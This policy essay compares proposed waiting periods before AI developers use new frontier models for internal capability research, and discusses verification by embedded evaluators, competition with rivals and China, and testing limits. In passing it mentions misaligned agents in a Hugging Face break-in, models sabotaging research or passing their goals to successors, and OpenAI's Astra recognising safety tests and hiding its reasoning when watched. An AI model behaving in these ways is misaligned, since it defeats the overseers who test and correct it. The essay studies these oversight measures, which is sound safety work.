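A digital fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file, in this case the model's weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the string, so the auditor holds nothing worth stealing. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, so the company can't file one checkpoint's fingerprint and then pass off a newer checkpoint as the one it filed. The waiting period starts only when the company files, which gives it a reason to file early.

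However, a fingerprint shows only that a file existed on a certain date. To know that the same file is running on the company's servers, the auditor would have to recompute the fingerprints of the models in use or trust the company's logs. Fingerprints can also be too sensitive. Developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, and the compressed copy has a new fingerprint even though it behaves almost the same as the original.

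Wang's rule covers any checkpoint the company wants to use, even if it never sells the model. Read literally, the rule would require a separate waiting period for a helpful-only version, because that version's weights differ from those of the public version. That seems right, since the helpful-only version has the weakest safeguards.

Applying the waiting period to every new version works less well for an agent that the company retrains every week. With a 10-day wait, staff would always be using a version between 10 and 17 days old, with one or two newer versions waiting. With a 90-day wait, about 13 versions would be waiting at any time, too many to test thoroughly. A practical rule would probably let minor updates share one waiting period, but it would need to define a minor update.

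Wang also makes an exception for emergencies. One example would be a cyberattack in progress that only the new model could help to stop. The exception would need narrow limits, because a company might call a rival's launch an emergency. One safeguard would be to require the company to tell the auditor the same day and use the model only for the emergency.

### Amodei's proposed law and Anthropic's 14 days

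In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He argued that an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

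Amodei (2026) followed this in November with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

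The wait would be one of five rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the others, which include risk assessments of internal training and use, and a power to block training or deployment if a model's capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. That power would let a regulator act on what testers found during the wait. Otherwise, a developer could start using a model internally after 90 days even if it had failed every test.

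Anthropic's own version is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research to make future models more capable. The commitment exempts safety work and does not rule out other uses, such as fixing bugs in a product. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a first small step. According to Global News, Amodei said the company might lengthen it, and that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

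Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Global News reports that the delay helped Anthropic assign more people to security work and to monitoring. It also helped the company track down and repair more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. No incident had prompted the delay, according to Amodei, who said Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January.

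Unlike a waiting period, the delay helps protect the new model's weights from theft, because Anthropic can improve its security before the weights exist. But Anthropic has not promised to repeat the delay for later models.

### Older models only, or public models only

One option in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a far longer wait. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

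Jacob Brinton, who estimated the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, would allow only publicly released models to do AI research, with no minimum number of days after release. Patel's proposal is stricter because it requires 90 days of public use first.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* gives the main argument for this order, recommending that companies release models capable of automating AI research before using them for it. If a misaligned model fully automates AI research, it can shape the goals of every model after it, so a safety test before a later launch will probably come too late. Public use gives many more people a chance to discover what a model can do, in settings where mistakes matter less.

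The post acknowledges that early release may help people misuse a model. Early release also lets rivals use the model for their own research, which the post calls plausibly the biggest downside. Brinton's rule would also increase the pressure to finish release tests quickly, because a company would have to launch a model before the model could help with its research.

Anthropic currently follows the opposite order. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but it can still use a new model in capability research after 14 days. The pause protects the public from misuse but could widen the gap that worries Brinton.

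| Proposal | Start of the clock | What is blocked | What is exempt | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Filing of the checkpoint's fingerprint | All internal work | Safety testing, and emergencies | The auditor that holds the fingerprints |
| Amodei's proposed law, 60 to 90 days | Apparently the end of training, as in Anthropic's version | Research to improve future models' capabilities | Other uses | Embedded evaluators, with an agency able to extend the wait |
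| Anthropic, 14 days | End of training | Research to improve future models' capabilities | Safety work and other uses | Anthropic, with METR's embedded team able to check |
| AI Futures Project, nine months | End of training | Conducting or assisting AI research | Ideally testing, monitoring and safety research | Auditors with extensive internal access |
| Brinton, no fixed period | No clock; the condition is public release | AI research | Other uses | Anyone can see a release, but only insiders can see the research |

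Wang's rule blocks the most work, though at first for the shortest time. It is also the only one that clearly covers mid-training checkpoints. This matters because Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of that model's own development. If a waiting period starts only when training ends, an unfinished model might help improve itself before the wait begins.

### How embedded evaluators would check a wait

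Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In the September essay, Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their job would include checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing the training process as well as finished models.

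To check a 14-day wait, they would need to do four things:

1. Find the date on which training ended, from the company's training records.
2. Check the usage logs to see when staff first used the model.
3. Read a sample of its early sessions and decide whether each was capability research, safety work or something else.
4. Talk privately to staff, who may know of uses that the logs don't show.

The first two steps are fairly mechanical, but the third requires judgment. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn it with some practice. It also suggests using AI models as assistants, because a company can wipe their memories afterwards to protect its secrets.

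Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than any other developer has. According to Reuters, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems since October, with access roughly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. These exclusions shouldn't prevent it from checking compliance with a waiting period, which depends mostly on dates and logs.

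Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest, does narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised similar access, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House agreement on independent evaluations. But thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Reuters earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

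Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This is a convincing objection to calling their work a full audit, but checking a waiting period is a much smaller job, at least for a company that finishes a new frontier model every month or two.

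### Three models under a 14-day and a 90-day wait

The three unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic show how much the length of a waiting period matters. The public record gives only approximate dates for when Anthropic finished training them, so the table assumes exact dates.

| Model | Training ends | May do capability research after 14 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 15 July | 29 July | 13 October |
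| Model 3 | 31 August | 14 September | 29 November |
| Model 4 | 15 October | 29 October | 13 January |

With a 14-day wait, staff could have used Model 2 to help build Model 3 for 33 of the 47 days before Model 3 was finished, or 70% of the time. With a 90-day wait, Model 2 would not have been available until two days before Model 4 was finished, so staff would have had to build both Model 3 and Model 4 with the help of Mythos 5 or an older model.

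If a company finishes a new model every $g$ days and waits $w$ days, each model can help for a share

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{w}{g}\right)$$

of the time spent on its immediate successor. A wait longer than the gap between models therefore always skips a generation. It does not stop progress, because an older model is always available and several waits can run at once. (Companies also develop models in parallel, so the real effect would be less tidy.)

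By the same formula, a fixed wait becomes more restrictive as development speeds up. A 14-day wait is a mild restriction when models are 45 days apart, but if they were 14 days apart, no model could help build the next one.

The cost to researchers also depends on how fast AI help is improving. If the value of that help doubles every $h$ days, using a model that is $w$ days behind costs a share $1-2^{-w/h}$ of it:

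| Wait | Value lost if AI help doubles in value every year | Value lost if it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 10% |
| 90 days | 16% | 50% |
| Nine months | 40% | 87% |

The doubling times are only illustrations. They support the AI Futures Project's argument that people who doubt AI will greatly speed up research have little reason to oppose the project's rule, because it would burden companies little if the doubters are right.

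At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, models gain about 1 point on the AECI capability index in 14 days and about 6.4 points in 90 days. A 90-day wait would therefore leave researchers using models that trail the newest one by almost as much as Opus 4.6 trails Mythos Preview.

### Greenblatt's case for a calendar

Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety requirements before internal use would cause more rushing than requirements at release do. Staff want to use a new model as soon as it works, often well before the company has planned a launch. If they can't use it until somebody finishes a test or a report, that person will be under pressure to hurry every time. Greenblatt prefers reports on a fixed schedule, such as quarterly, because no model has to wait for them.

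This objection is good against a test that a model must pass before internal use, but weaker against a fixed wait. A company gains nothing by hurrying its testers if the wait lasts 14 days regardless. The pressure on testers returns if an agency can extend the wait after a bad result, because staff would have a reason to avoid finding one. It also returns if the company must publish a full report before the wait ends.

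A legislature could avoid most of this by keeping the wait and the report separate. Testers would look for serious problems during the wait and write up their findings for the next quarterly report. No model would be delayed just because the next report wasn't due yet, so between reports the company would have only the safety buffer for protection.

A wait also removes one of the perverse incentives of a release test. A company cannot avoid the wait by keeping its model internal.

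### Deciding what counts

Anthropic's waiting period applies to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which models do. A company that judged this by AECI could perhaps say that Model 2 hardly advanced the frontier, even though it was better able to substitute for Anthropic's researchers and so was the kind of model the waiting period was meant for.

The nine-month rule avoids this problem by covering every model, but it requires training to have a clear end. If a company trains a year-old model for another week on research tasks, the model could count as a year old or brand new. The rule could restart the waiting period after any further training, but that would discourage companies from training their models to behave better.

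The exemption for safety work may be the largest loophole. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because most research involves both and the company knows far more about it. In a related proposal, the group would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. The share would start at about 5% and rise to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked. Companies would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, because their competitors could freely use the results. The group suggests that a rule on older models could then ban newer ones from all AI research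 outside this published share, so that auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research.

### Losing ground to rivals

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that no company wants to slow down first, because each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its wait.

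Competition probably explains much of the difference between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling six weeks a "very substantial" delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead, but a law would impose the same wait on its American rivals. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any intervention should avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies.

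A common rule has some industry support. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed the September essay. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The risk of falling behind China depends on how large the American lead is and how much of China's progress relies on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at about seven months by public release date, and adds two months because American companies hold models back for longer. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that with limits on computing power or on automated research, the US would lose a sizable part of its lead but probably not all of it.

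Suppose a 90-day wait slowed American progress by a fifth, which would be a large effect at present. After a year, the United States would have lost about 2.4 months of its seven-to-nine-month lead. It could sustain that loss for a few years at most, and probably for less time if AI help became much more valuable. The AI Futures Project accepts that slowing down in one country can gain only a year or so of extra time, and says the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it.

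The type of wait also affects America's lead over China. ChinaTalk expects longer delays before public release to preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. Amodei's wait does not delay release, so a Chinese developer could study a new American model from its launch, while the company that made it could not yet use it for research. Patel's rule has the same drawback, but under Brinton's the company and its rivals could start working with the model at the same time. Amodei would compensate with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

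### Who would control the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker also reports his view that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write them and shut out newcomers. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

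A fixed waiting period is harder for officials to abuse than most kinds of regulation. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could misuse subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a simple numerical limit applies to every frontier company equally. A 90-day wait would too, but an agency could abuse the power to extend it, so a law should cap extensions, require published reasons and allow appeals.

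The objection that regulation keeps out newcomers is weaker for a waiting period than for a licence. A start-up below the frontier would not have to wait, and filing a fingerprint costs almost nothing. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would be unlikely to request either. But companies would still have a strong interest in how a law defined the frontier and safety work, and they know more about both than legislators do.

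### Problems that take longer than the wait

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that recursive self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, six of 90 days almost 18 months, and six of nine months four and a half years.

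Fourteen days is also short for testing, since it contains ten working days, half of what is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. miclchen notes that under AEF-1, a 2025 standard, substantially new systems also often need at least 20 business days. Wang's initial 10 days would contain only six to eight working days. Either waiting period gives testers time to run existing tests and stop a model with obvious faults, but leaves little time to design tests for a new kind of model.

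More time for testing helps only if the tests are informative. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A longer wait might have let them try other methods, but they might still have been unable to tell.

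Some faults appear only when a model does real work. Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview by monitoring internal use, after a 24-hour review had missed it. A 90-day version of Wang's rule could have left such behaviour undiscovered for three months, because staff could not have given the model ordinary tasks. Anthropic's narrower waiting period allows those tasks, so staff can observe how a model behaves before it works on the next one, but they are also exposed to any harmful behaviour.

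The two kinds of wait could follow one another. A new checkpoint might spend its first 10 days in safety testing only, then be used for ordinary work under close monitoring, and be used for capability research after 60 or 90 days. Testers would have 10 days to catch the worst faults before anyone relied on the model, and the company would have another 50 to 80 days to notice faults that take longer to appear.
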